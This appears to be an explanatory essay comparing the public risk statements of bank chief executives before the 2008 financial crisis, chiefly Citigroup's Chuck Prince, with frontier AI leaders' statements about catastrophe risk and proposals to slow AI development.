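# Bank leaders before the 2008 crisis as a comparison for AI leaders' statements about catastrophe risk

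## What is being compared, and what happened to the banks?

In the two years before the financial crisis of September 2008, the heads of large American and European banks often spoke about the dangers in their business on earnings calls, at investor conferences and in interviews. Most of these risk statements (public remarks by a company's leader about how likely or serious a harm from the business is) were reassurances, which presented the danger as small, contained or well managed. Several of the banks later needed a government rescue or a hurried sale, and one went bankrupt.

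The heads of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also make risk statements. Some concern catastrophe risk, the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or lasting loss of human control. Many of these are alarms, meaning they present the danger as large or insufficiently controlled. In 2023 The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* described the odd position of leaders who warn of grave risks from a technology they are racing one another to build.

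Bank leaders mostly said that things were fine as they carried on with business, while AI leaders are carrying on despite saying that things may go terribly wrong. The two groups are worth comparing because in both industries fierce competitors have at times sounded much alike. When five rival chief executives say the same thing, each may have studied the evidence, or they may be taking their views from one another.

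Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which he founded with other former OpenAI staff in 2021. Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Elon Musk runs xAI. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta and Satya Nadella's Microsoft also train large models. In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing", the term used that year for deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier AI without stopping it. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed him, as Das reported in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (2026).

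### Three ways to agree

Suppose six schools in one town plan a sports day for the same Friday. All six head teachers hear a radio forecast of fair weather and go ahead. They agree because they have common information, meaning news or data that everyone sees, and not because they copied each other.

Now suppose one head teacher sees black clouds building near her school but goes ahead anyway because the other five are going ahead. This is herding, which means acting or speaking as others do because they do, rather than on one's own evidence. Her reasons may be sensible, since parents will blame the weather if it pours on all six schools, but will blame her if she cancels alone and the sun comes out. Economists call this reputational herding, in which people follow others because they expect to be judged less harshly for being wrong with their peers than for being wrong alone.

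The same public behavior by bankers or AI executives can fit several explanations. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know what each leader read and said inside their company, which usually comes out late, if at all.

### From a mortgage to a super-senior slice

The danger bank leaders described began with ordinary home loans. In the 2000s, mortgage lenders often sold a loan to a Wall Street firm within weeks of making it. The firm pooled several thousand such loans and sold bonds to investors, who received the borrowers' monthly payments.

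The firm cut the pool into slices that absorbed losses in a fixed order, so some bonds were riskier than others. For example, a $100 million pool might have a bottom slice of $5 million, a middle slice of $15 million and a top slice of $80 million. If defaults cost the pool $8 million, the bottom slice loses all $5 million, the middle slice loses $3 million, and the top slice loses nothing. Rating agencies gave top slices their best grade, AAA, and investors all over the world wanted them.

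Middle slices were harder to sell, so Wall Street firms bought them from many different pools, put them into a new pool, and cut that one up as well. The result was a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a pool of debts whose slices absorb losses in a fixed order. Its super-senior slice would lose money last, and before the crisis bankers and rating agencies regarded it as AAA or safer.

That rating depended on the middle slices not all failing together. A local shock, such as a factory closure in Ohio, might ruin a few of them and leave the rest unharmed. But suppose house prices fall across the whole country and every pool loses $20 million of its $100 million. Those losses wipe out the bottom and middle slices of each pool, while the top slice loses nothing. Because the CDO consists entirely of middle slices, all of it becomes worthless, including the super-senior slice. Real middle slices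 were often only a few percent of their pool, much thinner than in this example, so a smaller difference in losses could take them from sound to worthless.

Super-senior slices paid little interest because they seemed so safe. Few investors wanted to buy them, and some banks kept them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, reported in January 2011 that Merrill Lynch's top managers had been surprised to find that their firm held $55 billion of these slices, which proved costly.

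### Leveraged loans and runs

Banks were also exposed, separately from housing, through leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already carry a lot of debt. These loans often fund private equity buyouts, in which an investment firm buys a company mainly with borrowed money. The bank promises the loan when the deal is signed and plans to sell most of it to investors by the time the deal closes some months later. If investors no longer want to buy it by then, the bank still has to lend the money and is left holding the debt it planned to sell.

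Banks can sometimes survive losses on either kind of asset. These losses were so dangerous because of how the banks financed what they owned. The large investment banks held assets that would pay back over years, and they financed much of them with overnight loans that they asked lenders to renew each day. A lender who thinks the bank is probably sound may still refuse, because if other lenders leave first, the bank will run out of cash and the remaining lenders will have to compete for whatever is left. If enough lenders reason this way, the result is a run, which can destroy a bank whose assets would eventually have been worth enough to cover its debts.

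The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five big American investment banks, had $11.8 billion of capital and $383.6 billion of liabilities at the end of 2007, and was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight. By one measure, some of the five had only $1 of capital for every $40 of assets, so a fall of less than 3 percent in the value of those assets would have wiped them out.

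A bank's soundness thus depended partly on its lenders' confidence in it, which matters when interpreting what its chief executive said publicly in 2007.

### The collapse in order

- Mid-2006: American house prices peak and start to fall. Many borrowers with weak credit records (the "subprime" market) had counted on refinancing as their houses rose in value. Now they cannot, and defaults climb.
- April 2007: New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, files for bankruptcy.
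- June 2007: Two Bear Stearns hedge funds that had invested heavily in mortgage securities collapse. Officials regard them as "relatively unique", although many other funds hold similar assets.
- July 2007: Rating agencies downgrade hundreds of mortgage securities, and investors begin refusing new leveraged loans. Early in the month Chuck Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, makes his remark about having to dance while the music plays.
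- August 2007: On the 9th the French bank BNP Paribas stops withdrawals from three funds because it can no longer put a price on their mortgage holdings. Banks grow wary of lending to one another, and the European Central Bank lends them about €95 billion in a day.
- September 2007: Depositors queue outside branches of Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank that had relied on short-term borrowing from the markets.
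- October and November 2007: Merrill Lynch and Citigroup announce losses of billions of dollars, mostly on CDOs. Merrill's chief executive, Stan O'Neal, leaves on October 30 and Prince on November 4.
- March 2008: Bear Stearns's lenders desert it within a few days. On the 16th JPMorgan Chase agrees to buy it, with financial support from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.
- September 2008: On the 7th the US government takes control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies. On the 15th Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy. The next day the Federal Reserve lends $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which had sold guarantees on super-senior slices. Credit markets seize up and the recession, already under way, deepens.

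Lehman failed fifteen months after the Bear Stearns funds did, and throughout that time bank leaders were answering questions about a danger that was already visible.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that the people in charge had ignored or discounted many warnings, including unsustainable house prices and widespread reports of predatory lending. It remarked that too many of the firms "were thinking alike" in their borrowing. However, only six of the ten commissioners endorsed the report, and three of the dissenters objected that housing bubbles and bank failures also struck European countries with quite different rules. "Thinking alike" could also describe either herding or common information, since bankers who copied one another would have ended up holding the same securities as bankers who had each trusted the same AAA rating.

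### Earlier comparisons with AI

Writers on AI have used Prince's remark mainly to talk about money. The Business Times' *If AI looks like a bubble, acts like a bubble, then…* applied it to investors who can see that AI shares are too expensive but won't sell while prices are still rising. Johnsson (2026), in *When the music stops*, applied the same metaphor of music and dancing to AI start-up valuations, without naming Prince, and took the dot-com bubble as his precedent. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, does draw on the 2008 crisis. It argues that the economy depends so heavily on AI investment, and that the financing is so opaque, that a fall in the market could turn into an economy-wide crash. It urges Congress to prepare reforms beforehand.

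These are warnings that AI may disappoint its investors. Catastrophe risk comes instead from AI systems becoming too capable for anyone to control. If anyone has applied Prince's remark to AI leaders' statements about catastrophe, the comparison has not spread widely.

The crisis has also come up in arguments about AI safety without reference to Prince. The closest case is *the rhetoric of ruin*, a blog post from July 2026 that uses a passage from a 2019 TED talk on synthetic biology by the writer Rob Reid. He argued that society cannot ask a small group of experts both to contain a technology and to exploit it, because it had tried that with finance, and the experts had cut corners, kept the gains and left everyone else with a $22 trillion bill. The post calls this "amazingly prescient" about the leaders of AI companies. It also points out that those leaders are themselves predicting devastation,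 which makes the comparison with bankers awkward. Reid's complaint was about the experts' conduct and who pays for it, not about why bankers had sounded alike.

The atomic bomb is a more familiar comparison for AI than banking. At a New York lunch in December 2025, somebody asked Altman whether he felt like J. Robert Oppenheimer, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026). A commentary in Fortune (2026) rejected the nuclear analogy because private companies, not states, build advanced AI. It proposed instead a regulatory model based on the international rules that make banks guard against money laundering and terrorist financing. Those rules deal with crimes that pass through banks, whereas the 2008 crisis involved risks that banks took on themselves.

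In September 2026, two former US Treasury secretaries, Hank Paulson and Robert Rubin, proposed a presidential working group on AI. They modelled it on the one for financial markets, which in their view has let competitors meet and gather facts without antitrust trouble. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) reported the plan with approval but did not go into either man's history. Paulson chaired the financial working group as Treasury secretary in the summer of 2007, when, as the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission recorded, he was publicly assuring people that the subprime trouble would be contained. Rubin sat on Citigroup's board at the time and briefly became its chairman after Prince left. Their experience may well be why they want such a group for AI, but it is weak evidence that regular meetings between officials and competitors stop an industry from reassuring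 itself.

Amodei has proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and check their safety practices. Savage Minds' *Counterfeit Righteousness* reports that the proposal includes a comparison to the supervisors whom bank regulators place among a bank's staff. Regulators had examiners on site at Citigroup in 2007. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and other regulators could have clamped down on the bank's excesses before the crisis but did not.

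## What did Citigroup's chief executive mean by "still dancing"?

In mid-2007 Citigroup had about $2 trillion of assets and 350,000 staff. Chuck Prince, its chief executive since 2003, had started as a lawyer at one of the companies that later merged to form it, and he had no background in trading bonds. On July 9, he gave the Financial Times an interview in Japan about leveraged loans for private equity buyouts, a business in which Citigroup was one of the biggest lenders. The newspaper published the story online that evening and in print on July 10. Barry Popik's *We have to dance until the music stops* gives the headline as "Citigroup chief stays bullish on buy-outs".

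Investors were already demanding higher interest and more protection before they would buy buyout debt, banks had withdrawn some deals, and several that Citigroup was financing had run into difficulty. Prince denied that Citigroup was pulling back. "When the music stops, in terms of liquidity, things will be complicated," he said, using "liquidity" to mean the supply of money available to invest. But he said that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance", and that Citigroup was "still dancing".

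### Three claims in one remark

Prince claimed that danger was coming, that it would not come soon, and that Citigroup could not pull out before it did. People who quote him usually have only one of these claims in mind, and some have proved much more accurate than others.

Prince was right about the danger. In the interview, excerpted at length on the finance blog Naked Capitalism, he predicted that one day a shock would be so large that buyers would stop rushing in and "the liquidity will go the other way". His warning was mild, and he didn't say when this would happen.

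"I don't think we're at that point," he said next, and he was wrong. He reasoned that the pools of money in the markets had grown so deep that only a much bigger shock than in the past could disturb them. As evidence, he mentioned that Wall Street banks and hedge funds had seen a bargain in troubled subprime mortgage lenders and bought them up. The reporters led their story with his reassurance, which held for about a month. *Bubble, bubble, toil and trouble* (2007), a column in the South African Mail & Guardian, said on August 6 that the dancing had stopped the week before, and three days later BNP Paribas froze its funds.

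Prince's reassurance was not obviously foolish in early July. Naked Capitalism predicted that he would regret the interview, but agreed that subprime losses alone were too small to cause a general credit contraction. The blog was more worried about tighter money in Asia and the Gulf. On the day the story appeared in print, Time noted that defaults on risky corporate debt were at their lowest since 1995. Prince and one of his sharpest critics had drawn the same wrong conclusion about subprime from the same public data. The reassurance alone is therefore poor evidence that Prince was saying something he did not believe.

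Prince also claimed that Citigroup had no choice but to keep dancing. A commentator in The Independent, writing shortly before Prince testified to the official inquiry in 2010, thought the instructive words in his remark were "got to".

Prince later complained that the Financial Times liked to repeat his line about dancing without the opening words about things becoming complicated. The newspaper's original story included those words, but many later retellings have left them out, which makes him sound as if he saw no danger.

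### Why a bank could not stop alone

Prince explained himself on March 17, 2010, in a confidential interview with the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (*Interview of Charles O. Prince*, 2010). He said private equity firms had pushed the banks into lending on terms that were very good for the borrower and bad for the lender. Naked Capitalism had described in 2007 how, on some of these loans, a struggling company could stop paying interest and the bank could not force a reorganization.

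Prince thought no big bank could give up this lending on its own. If one refused, the buyout firm would go to its competitors, and the bad loans would get made anyway. The banks couldn't agree to stop together either. He said that if he had phoned the other chief executives to propose it, lawyers would have told him he was "going to go to jail", because competition law forbids rivals to agree on the terms they offer. Only a regulator could make them all tighten their lending at once.

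Prince also confirmed to the inquiry that he had asked regulators to curb some of the banks' riskier practices. A lawyer for the inquiry read him a passage from *On the Brink* (2010), a memoir published a few weeks earlier by Hank Paulson, who had been Treasury secretary at the time. It describes a dinner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on June 26, 2007, thirteen days before the Financial Times interview. Prince asked there whether regulators might step in, given how fierce the competition was. Paulson wrote that Prince was basically asking whether they could not "order us not to take all these risks". Prince did not remember the date, but he remembered a dinner that summer with the heads of almost all the big banks and securities firms.

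Prince very probably did ask for such an order. Paulson published the story before Prince gave his account, and it doesn't make Paulson look good, because the Treasury and the Federal Reserve issued no such order before investors began refusing buyout loans in July. The interviewer had also reminded Prince that he was legally bound to tell government investigators the truth. There is still some reason for doubt, because the story makes a disgraced banker look far-sighted and Prince had just heard it read aloud when he gave his account.

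Paulson remembered a request from Prince about "all these risks", but Prince said he had meant only the lending to private equity firms. If Prince is right, the order he wanted would not have covered the mortgage securities that later caused most of the damage.

The dinner helps explain the "got to" in the newspaper remark. Two weeks earlier, Prince had privately told officials that the loans were on poor terms and that banks needed someone to make them stop. In public he still spoke of having to continue, but he left out the complaint and the request.

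### Ballplayers without contracts

Prince testified alongside Robert Rubin, the former Citigroup director, on April 8, 2010, the second day of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's hearing *Subprime Lending and Securitization and Government-Sponsored Enterprises (GSEs)* (2010). By then his "still dancing" remark had come to stand for the recklessness of the whole industry. *Citigroup bosses under fire for role in credit meltdown* (Foley, 2010) reports that Prince compared a securities business to a baseball team whose players have no contracts and can join another team any day. He said that if he had told his bankers to sit out a market for a year or so, "until things become more rational", he would have had nobody left to run the business afterwards.

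With that phrase about becoming rational, Prince admitted that he had thought the lending irrational while Citigroup was doing it. He argued that unilateral restraint (holding back from a risky activity while competitors continue) would have made his staff leave. In 2007, Time magazine had suggested a simpler reason to keep lending: nobody can know when a boom will end, so a bank that leaves early may give up one, two or three years of fees while its competitors keep collecting them.

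Both arguments show that stopping would have been expensive, but not that it was impossible. Prince told the inquiry that he had turned down several deals in which his consumer division wanted to buy lower-quality assets, and that he had directed its staff not to make subprime loans while plenty of other lenders were making them. Perhaps that was easier because a consumer lending division does not depend on a few dozen people with their own clients. Still, these decisions suggest that he could refuse popular business when he thought the consequences were bearable.

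The baseball defense also explains only why Citigroup kept lending, not why Prince told a newspaper that the music was playing. The blog Naked Capitalism suggested that he had to talk up the market because Citigroup sold on most of the buyout loans it made and needed investors to keep buying them. A bank that publicly calls its own loans badly priced will have trouble selling the next batch. The blog inferred its explanation from how Citigroup made its money and had no inside knowledge. But if Prince had only been selling, he would probably not have volunteered that things would get "complicated". He may have been describing a trap he felt he was in while taking care not to frighten customers.

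### The losses came from somewhere else

The remark has become shorthand for the mortgage crisis, which annoyed Prince. He told the inquiry that it had "nothing to do with the mortgage business", and RealClearMarkets' *Commissioners Blast 2 Former Top Executives at Citigroup* (2010) reported that he made the same point at the hearing. He is right that "dancing" referred to buyout lending, but he overstates the point slightly, because he had also assured the Financial Times that trouble in the subprime market would not spoil the buyout boom.

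Citigroup's ruinous losses came from its super-senior CDO slices. Foley reported that it held $43 billion of them and had to write off $30 billion. The bank earned about $5 billion a quarter in good times, so the write-off equaled roughly a year and a half of profit. Chapter 12 of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report explains that Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and the Swiss bank UBS had to keep more and more of these slices as they continued making new CDOs. Prince said people "17 levels below" his office had decided to keep them.

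Prince's letter to the board on August 15, 2007, which the inquiry's lawyer went through with him, shows what he was worrying about that summer. "Whatever you have read, the reality is probably worse," he told the directors, and he called the situation dangerous, with few historical precedents. He discussed leveraged loans first and said Citigroup's exposure to subprime mortgages was more limited. He did not mention CDOs, although two weeks earlier someone had emailed him a presentation that put the whole industry's likely CDO losses at $50 billion to $100 billion. Asked why he had not mentioned CDOs, Prince said he doubted he had known Citigroup owned any.

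The letter is better evidence than anything he said in 2010, because he wrote it before he knew what would happen. In private he was much gloomier than he had been in the newspaper five weeks earlier, but he still wrongly thought Citigroup's main problem was the buyout loans.

Prince began asking about the super-senior slices in September, and held a series of meetings. Tom Maheras, who helped run the investment bank, and his colleague Randy Barker insisted that Citigroup would never lose a penny on them. Gary Crittenden, the chief financial officer, and David Bushnell, the chief risk officer, were more cautious. Prince eventually asked to meet Michael Raynes, who ran the CDO desk, and remembered him as "scared to death". Barker told Prince later that Raynes had expected to be fired on the spot. Raynes argued that the market was in a dip and the business would come back better than before.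 Prince thought Raynes was making a sales pitch, which was understandable because his job depended on defending the business.

### "Like a lunatic"

The inquiry's lawyer asked Prince what he could have done differently. Prince imagined that he had known about the slices in the spring of 2007, soon after the British bank HSBC ran into trouble with American mortgages. He would have walked into Maheras's office and told him to sell securities that had the highest possible rating, because Prince feared the worst housing crisis since the Depression. "I think I would have sounded like a lunatic," he said.

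He was talking about giving an order inside his own bank, though people can easily misread the line as a claim about warning the public. Still, an idea that sounds mad to a chief executive's own head of trading will be even harder to present to shareholders.

Prince had good reasons for missing the danger. The rating agencies rated the slices above AAA, and regulators who worked in Citigroup's offices raised no objection. He had heard that Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, considered such slices as safe as US government bonds. Merrill Lynch, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, which were smaller and more specialized firms run by lifelong traders, missed the danger too. The slices made up about 2 percent of Citigroup's assets. Prince said that if somebody had told him there was a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster in that 2 percent, he could have done nothing with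 the information, because one could say the same about everything a bank owns.

Some people did see the danger, and Prince admitted that a few hedge funds had bet against housing. The weaker part of his argument is the assumption that he could only demand a sale or do nothing. He could have asked how much Citigroup would lose if house prices fell across the whole country, which nobody would have thought insane. Supervisors criticized Citigroup for doing too little testing of this kind, according to notes from a 2007 meeting at the New York Fed that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission quoted at the hearing. A bank can survive losing a tenth of the value of 2 percent of its assets, but losing 70 percent of their value, as Citigroup did, endangers its thin layer of capital. Prince came close to saying this when he remarked that risk consists of how likely something is and how bad it would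 be, and that his people had judged the likelihood small.

His explanation also depends on Citigroup's experts having been as sure as Maheras was. By September, two of the most senior people in his own meetings had doubts, and nobody seems to have thought they were lunatics.

### From $13 billion to $55 billion

Citigroup's chief executive may not have known about the slices until September, but the bank's shareholders learned about them even later. On October 1, 2007, Citigroup released early news of its third-quarter results and a recorded message for investors, in which Crittenden said the bank had begun cutting its subprime exposure in January, when it saw the market changing. He said the exposure in its lending and structuring business had fallen from $24 billion at the start of the year to $13 billion at the end of June, and slightly further since. Anyone listening would have concluded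 that Citigroup had seen the trouble coming and got rid of almost half its exposure.

On November 4 Citigroup put the number at $55 billion. The new total included the bank's super-senior slices and its "liquidity puts", which were promises to buy certain short-term debts backed by such slices if outside investors no longer wanted them. Foley gives $43 billion for the CDO holdings, which leaves $12 billion, about what one would expect if $13 billion had "declined slightly". The October number therefore looks accurate for what it counted, but it covered less than a quarter of the total.

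Crittenden's colleagues had the larger numbers. Slides that Raynes prepared in September listed $24.5 billion of liquidity puts alone. Prince placed his meeting with Raynes in late September or early October, so he may have seen the slides before the recorded message went out. Prince answered "No" when the inquiry's lawyer asked whether he had ever questioned Crittenden about why the public number was so much lower than the internal ones. Prince's lawyers had first objected that "exposure" could mean many things and told him not to speculate.

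Citigroup may have innocently left the slices out of its list of dangerous assets because everyone there believed they could not lose money. But this meant that investors, who might have been less confident than Maheras, could not judge the risk for themselves.

The belief collapsed in October. On the 11th the rating agencies began downgrading large numbers of mortgage securities, and the market value of the top slices fell sharply. By Prince's account, the bank still expected to lose a few hundred million dollars when he left the office on a Friday late that month. The next day Crittenden phoned him in his car and said the loss would be about $8 billion. Prince went home and told his wife he would resign if the number was right. On Monday he checked the calculations, decided they were correct, and handed his resignation to the lead director.

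Prince said several directors spent days trying to talk him out of resigning, but he advised them to accept because the bank needed a leader who still had some credibility. CNNMoney later wrote that he had been "shown the door". The two accounts may not differ much, since the board accepted his resignation within the week and so cannot have tried very hard to keep him. His departure and the $55 billion figure both became public on November 4.

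In July 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces rules on what American companies tell investors, accused Citigroup of misleading investors in 2007 about its exposure to subprime mortgages. Citigroup agreed to pay $75 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the charge. Crittenden paid $100,000 and a former head of investor relations paid $80,000. The SEC did not charge Prince.

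The $13 billion figure was a more serious failure of public communication than the remark about dancing. Investors who heard it in October 2007 had no way of knowing what it left out, while readers of the Financial Times that July could see that Prince was giving an opinion and could disagree with it.

### How far to trust him

Prince gave his interview and testimony a few months before the SEC settled. His reputation was ruined, and his lawyers were beside him at the interview. He also faced commissioners who resented how much money he had kept. Bill Thomas, the commission's vice chairman, told Prince and Rubin that an apology was not enough from people who had kept their pay after taxpayers put $45 billion into the bank. Prince replied, according to Foley, that he had kept almost all his Citigroup shares and lost most of his wealth.

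Prince was not the only witness with something to protect. American Banker's *No One Was Sleeping as Citi Slipped* described a consensus at the hearing that the crisis was either impossible to foresee or something somebody else should have spotted. Prince blamed the rating agencies and the regulators. "The Fed saw everything," he said, according to Courthouse News. In an April 2008 letter to Citigroup's board, the Federal Reserve had criticized senior managers for letting their drive for revenue growth take priority over proper risk management. When the inquiry's lawyer read him parts of this letter, Prince answered that the Fed had not understood the CDO positions either. Both criticisms may be correct.

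Supervisors' notes from 2007 support Prince's claim that he did not know about the bank's CDO exposure. They record that its nature and size had surprised many senior managers and directors. The supervisors also wrote that senior management had not fully appreciated the risk in the buyout loans it had promised but not yet sold. Prince saw trouble coming in these loans and knew that their terms were bad, but he may still have underestimated how much the bank could lose on them.

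His memory was also unreliable on details. He told the inquiry that an October 31 board presentation pointed to a loss of a couple of hundred million dollars and contained nothing that would have alarmed a director. Yet by his own account he had heard about the $8 billion the weekend before and had already resigned. The staff may have prepared the slides earlier, or he may have confused two meetings. He said he could no longer tell that month's meetings apart. He also did not recognize the name of Richard Bowen, a Citigroup underwriter who said he had warned senior executives about bad mortgages in 2006.

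He admitted that he had thought the buyout loans were poor business and that he had never asked Crittenden about the $13 billion. These admissions deserve more trust because they worked against him.

Prince's statements about what he would have done are the hardest to judge. Near the end of the interview, the lawyer asked whether he could have told his traders to protect the bank against losses if he had known in 2006 what Citigroup owned. Prince replied that "the answer that helps me" was yes, but that this was too simple. Everybody knew that lending standards were lax, he said, and everybody believed the slices were safe anyway. His reply sounds candid and perhaps was, but either answer would have helped him, since a yes would put the blame on the people who did not tell him and a no would put it on the whole industry. An hour or two earlier, he had said that with the right information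 he would have acted.

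## How alike were bank leaders' statements, and who broke ranks?

Most remarks that people still quote from 2007 and 2008 are famous because events made them look foolish. Morgenson (2008), in *The Reckoning*, opened her New York Times account of AIG's near-collapse with one from Joseph Cassano, who ran the part of AIG that sold guarantees on super-senior slices. He had said thirteen months earlier that he could hardly imagine "losing one dollar in any of those transactions".

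A collection of famous quotations can't show how common reassurance was before the crisis or how often it proved wrong. Writers rarely quote bankers who correctly said their firms were sound, or dull reassurances that proved wrong. To measure both, a researcher would have to score the language in every large bank's earnings calls from the same months, including those of banks that came through well, without knowing which banks had failed.

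Quotations also lose their context, as Prince's did. Cassano was speaking on August 9, 2007, the day BNP Paribas froze its funds. AIG's *Q2 FY2007 Earnings Call Transcript* (2007) shows that he was responding to Tom Cholnoky, a Goldman Sachs analyst, who asked what sort of economy would cause losses on the slices AIG had guaranteed. AIG's managers replied that they had tested each deal against a severe recession lasting as long as the securities did, and required the slice to avoid any loss 99.85 percent of the time.

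Cassano was thus talking about defaults. Claims Journal's *AIG's Net Loss for Q2* (2008) reported that AIG took a $5.56 billion charge on the guarantees in the second quarter of 2008, but this was for a fall in their market value. Many of AIG's contracts required it to hand over cash to its customers as the slices lost value, so it could run out of money long before it learned whether Cassano had been right about defaults.

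### Eleven statements

The most reliable wordings are those the firms published themselves. Merrill Lynch (2007) printed Stan O'Neal's remark in its earnings release, and Bear Stearns (2008) put a denial by its chief executive, Alan Schwartz, in a press statement. In addition to AIG's transcript, there are transcripts of HSBC's call, *Trading Update* (2007), and of the results call held by Countrywide (2007), America's largest mortgage lender. American Banker's *2Q Earnings* (2007) quoted Merrill's finance chief. Angry Bear's *Bear Stearns reassured us again* reproduced a Reuters report of Schwartz's television interview. *Early 2007*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, quotes testimony by Paulson and by Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve.

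| Date | Speaker and occasion | What the speaker said | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 8, 2007 | Michael Geoghegan, chief executive of HSBC, call with analysts | The mortgage losses were "a particular thing" to do with adjustable-rate loans, and "the economy is strong" | A recession began in December |
| March 28, 2007 | Ben Bernanke, testimony to Congress | The effect of subprime on the economy and markets "seems likely to be contained" | Banks grew afraid to lend to one another in August |
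| March 28, 2007 | Hank Paulson, testimony to Congress | For the economy as a whole, "it appears to be contained" | His department took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008 |
| July 17, 2007 | Stan O'Neal, chief executive of Merrill Lynch, earnings release | "Another strong quarter" in a market that was at times "hostile" | He left on October 30 |
| July 17, 2007 | Jeffrey Edwards, Merrill's finance chief, earnings call | Subprime exposure was "limited, contained, and appropriately marked" | Merrill announced billions of dollars of losses in October |
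| July 24, 2007 | Angelo Mozilo, chief executive of Countrywide, earnings call | Conditions would stay difficult, but the firm was "well positioned to capitalize on opportunities" | Countrywide drew its whole emergency credit line in August and agreed in January to sell itself to Bank of America |
| August 9, 2007 | Martin Sullivan, chief executive of AIG, earnings call | AIG was "a very safe haven in stormy times" | He lost his job in June 2008 |
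| August 9, 2007 | Joseph Cassano, same call | He could hardly see a reasonable scenario of "losing $1" on the guarantees | AIG took its $5.56 billion charge a year later |
| March 10, 2008 | Alan Schwartz, press statement | Bear's "balance sheet, liquidity and capital remain strong" | He had to repeat the denial two days later |
| March 12, 2008 | Alan Schwartz, CNBC interview | He saw no "pressure on our liquidity, let alone a liquidity crisis" | Bear needed emergency funding on March 14 |
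| August 7, 2008 | AIG's management, earnings call | A quarterly loss of $5.36 billion did "not reflect the earnings power" of its businesses | The Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion on September 16 |

Richard Fuld, the head of Lehman Brothers, similarly told shareholders in April 2008 that the worst was over for the industry, five months before Lehman went bankrupt. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission named Lehman among the firms that had pushed deeper into risky lending as the bubble grew.

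### The trouble was somewhere else

None of the bank leaders in the table denied that something was going wrong, but they said the danger was in somebody else's business. Denial would have been absurd by the summer of 2007, and O'Neal and Mozilo both said openly that markets were bad.

Geoghegan said the problem was confined to one kind of mortgage, sold mainly in two years. Edwards said that Merrill had "many other pistons firing around the world". Mozilo expected weaker lenders to disappear and Countrywide to come out ahead of its surviving rivals. AIG's risk chief, Bob Lewis, said that the company's consumer lender had kept its standards when others relaxed theirs. He also said that Cassano's unit had stopped guaranteeing deals that included subprime mortgages at the end of 2005, before the worst loans were made.

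Some of these comparisons were true, including the last one. But being safer than its competitors doesn't protect a firm much if they are about to collapse and it owns the same kinds of bonds, because a firm that must sell mortgage securities in a panic lowers the price of everyone else's.

Edwards also supported his reassurance by pointing out that mortgages had brought in less than 2 percent of Merrill's revenue over six quarters. This was misleading because revenue doesn't measure potential losses, and super-senior slices earned very little. By July 2008, the firm had booked more than $37 billion of credit losses in three quarters, according to *Merrill Loses $4.65 Billion* (2008).

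Bernanke and Paulson used the word "contained" on the same day, and Edwards used it sixteen weeks later. The two officials meant that losses on subprime loans would not spread to the whole economy, while Edwards meant that Merrill's own holdings were small, so the shared word does not prove copying. Bernanke and Paulson may have agreed because they had access to much the same data and advice. Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission had reached a similar view in January, when they noted that the investment banks had lent to struggling subprime lenders but judged that none of the amounts were material.

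People outside the banks also found the reassurances convincing. After Merrill's results, David Trone of the broker Fox-Pitt Kelton wrote that the quarter contradicted "predictions of mortgage doom and gloom", and Michael Mayo of Deutsche Bank thought Merrill had handled the market's problems well. After Cassano's answer about losing $1, Cholnoky told him, "I agree with you", and said the market was overreacting. Sullivan replied that this was why he was sleeping a little easier at night. By then Cholnoky's own employer was pricing mortgage securities much lower than other firms were, but as an insurance analyst he may well have known nothing about the prices its traders used.

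### How the statements differed

Mozilo gave his listeners much more bad news than Cassano did. He cut Countrywide's profit forecast for the year from $3.50–$4.30 a share to $2.70–$3.30, and said that falling house prices might cost it more. His risk chief, John McMurray, then showed a chart of national house prices, which had fallen by 0.4 percent in the year to May 2007, the first national decline on the chart. Prices had fallen in half of metropolitan areas, after falling in hardly any from about 1999 until 2006.

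This was the start of the nationwide fall in house prices that super-senior slices could not withstand. McMurray announced it on a public call sixteen days before Cassano's remark.

Lewis, at AIG, said that even in a depression in which houses lost 30 to 40 percent of their value, 45 to 60 percent of borrowers would have to default before losses reached the AAA and AA bonds in AIG's investment portfolio. He regarded this as an extreme case, but national house prices later fell by more than a quarter. When a Lehman analyst asked whether AIG would have to write down any of those bonds, Lewis said no. A year later, AIG reported a $4.4 billion after-tax charge on its investments, which it blamed mainly on the housing and credit markets.

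Schwartz, by contrast, was responding in March 2008 to rumors that Bear Stearns was running out of cash. The rumors knocked 11 percent off its shares on March 10, The New York Sun reported in *Bear Stearns Denies Liquidity Crisis; Stock Posts Biggest Loss in 20 Years*. Two days later he said on CNBC that Bear still had about $17 billion in reserve and that he knew of no major dealer refusing to trade with it.

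Schwartz may have been telling the truth. Bear's finance chief, Sam Molinaro, insisted during a conference call on March 14 that the firm's cash position had been fine at the time of the interview, according to Salmon's *Liveblogging the Bear Stearns Conference Call*. SEC chairman Christopher Cox later testified that it fell from $12.4 billion to $2 billion on March 13 alone (Calculated Risk, 2008). Cox's starting figure is well below the $17 billion Schwartz had mentioned the day before, so either the money had begun to leave or the two men were counting different things.

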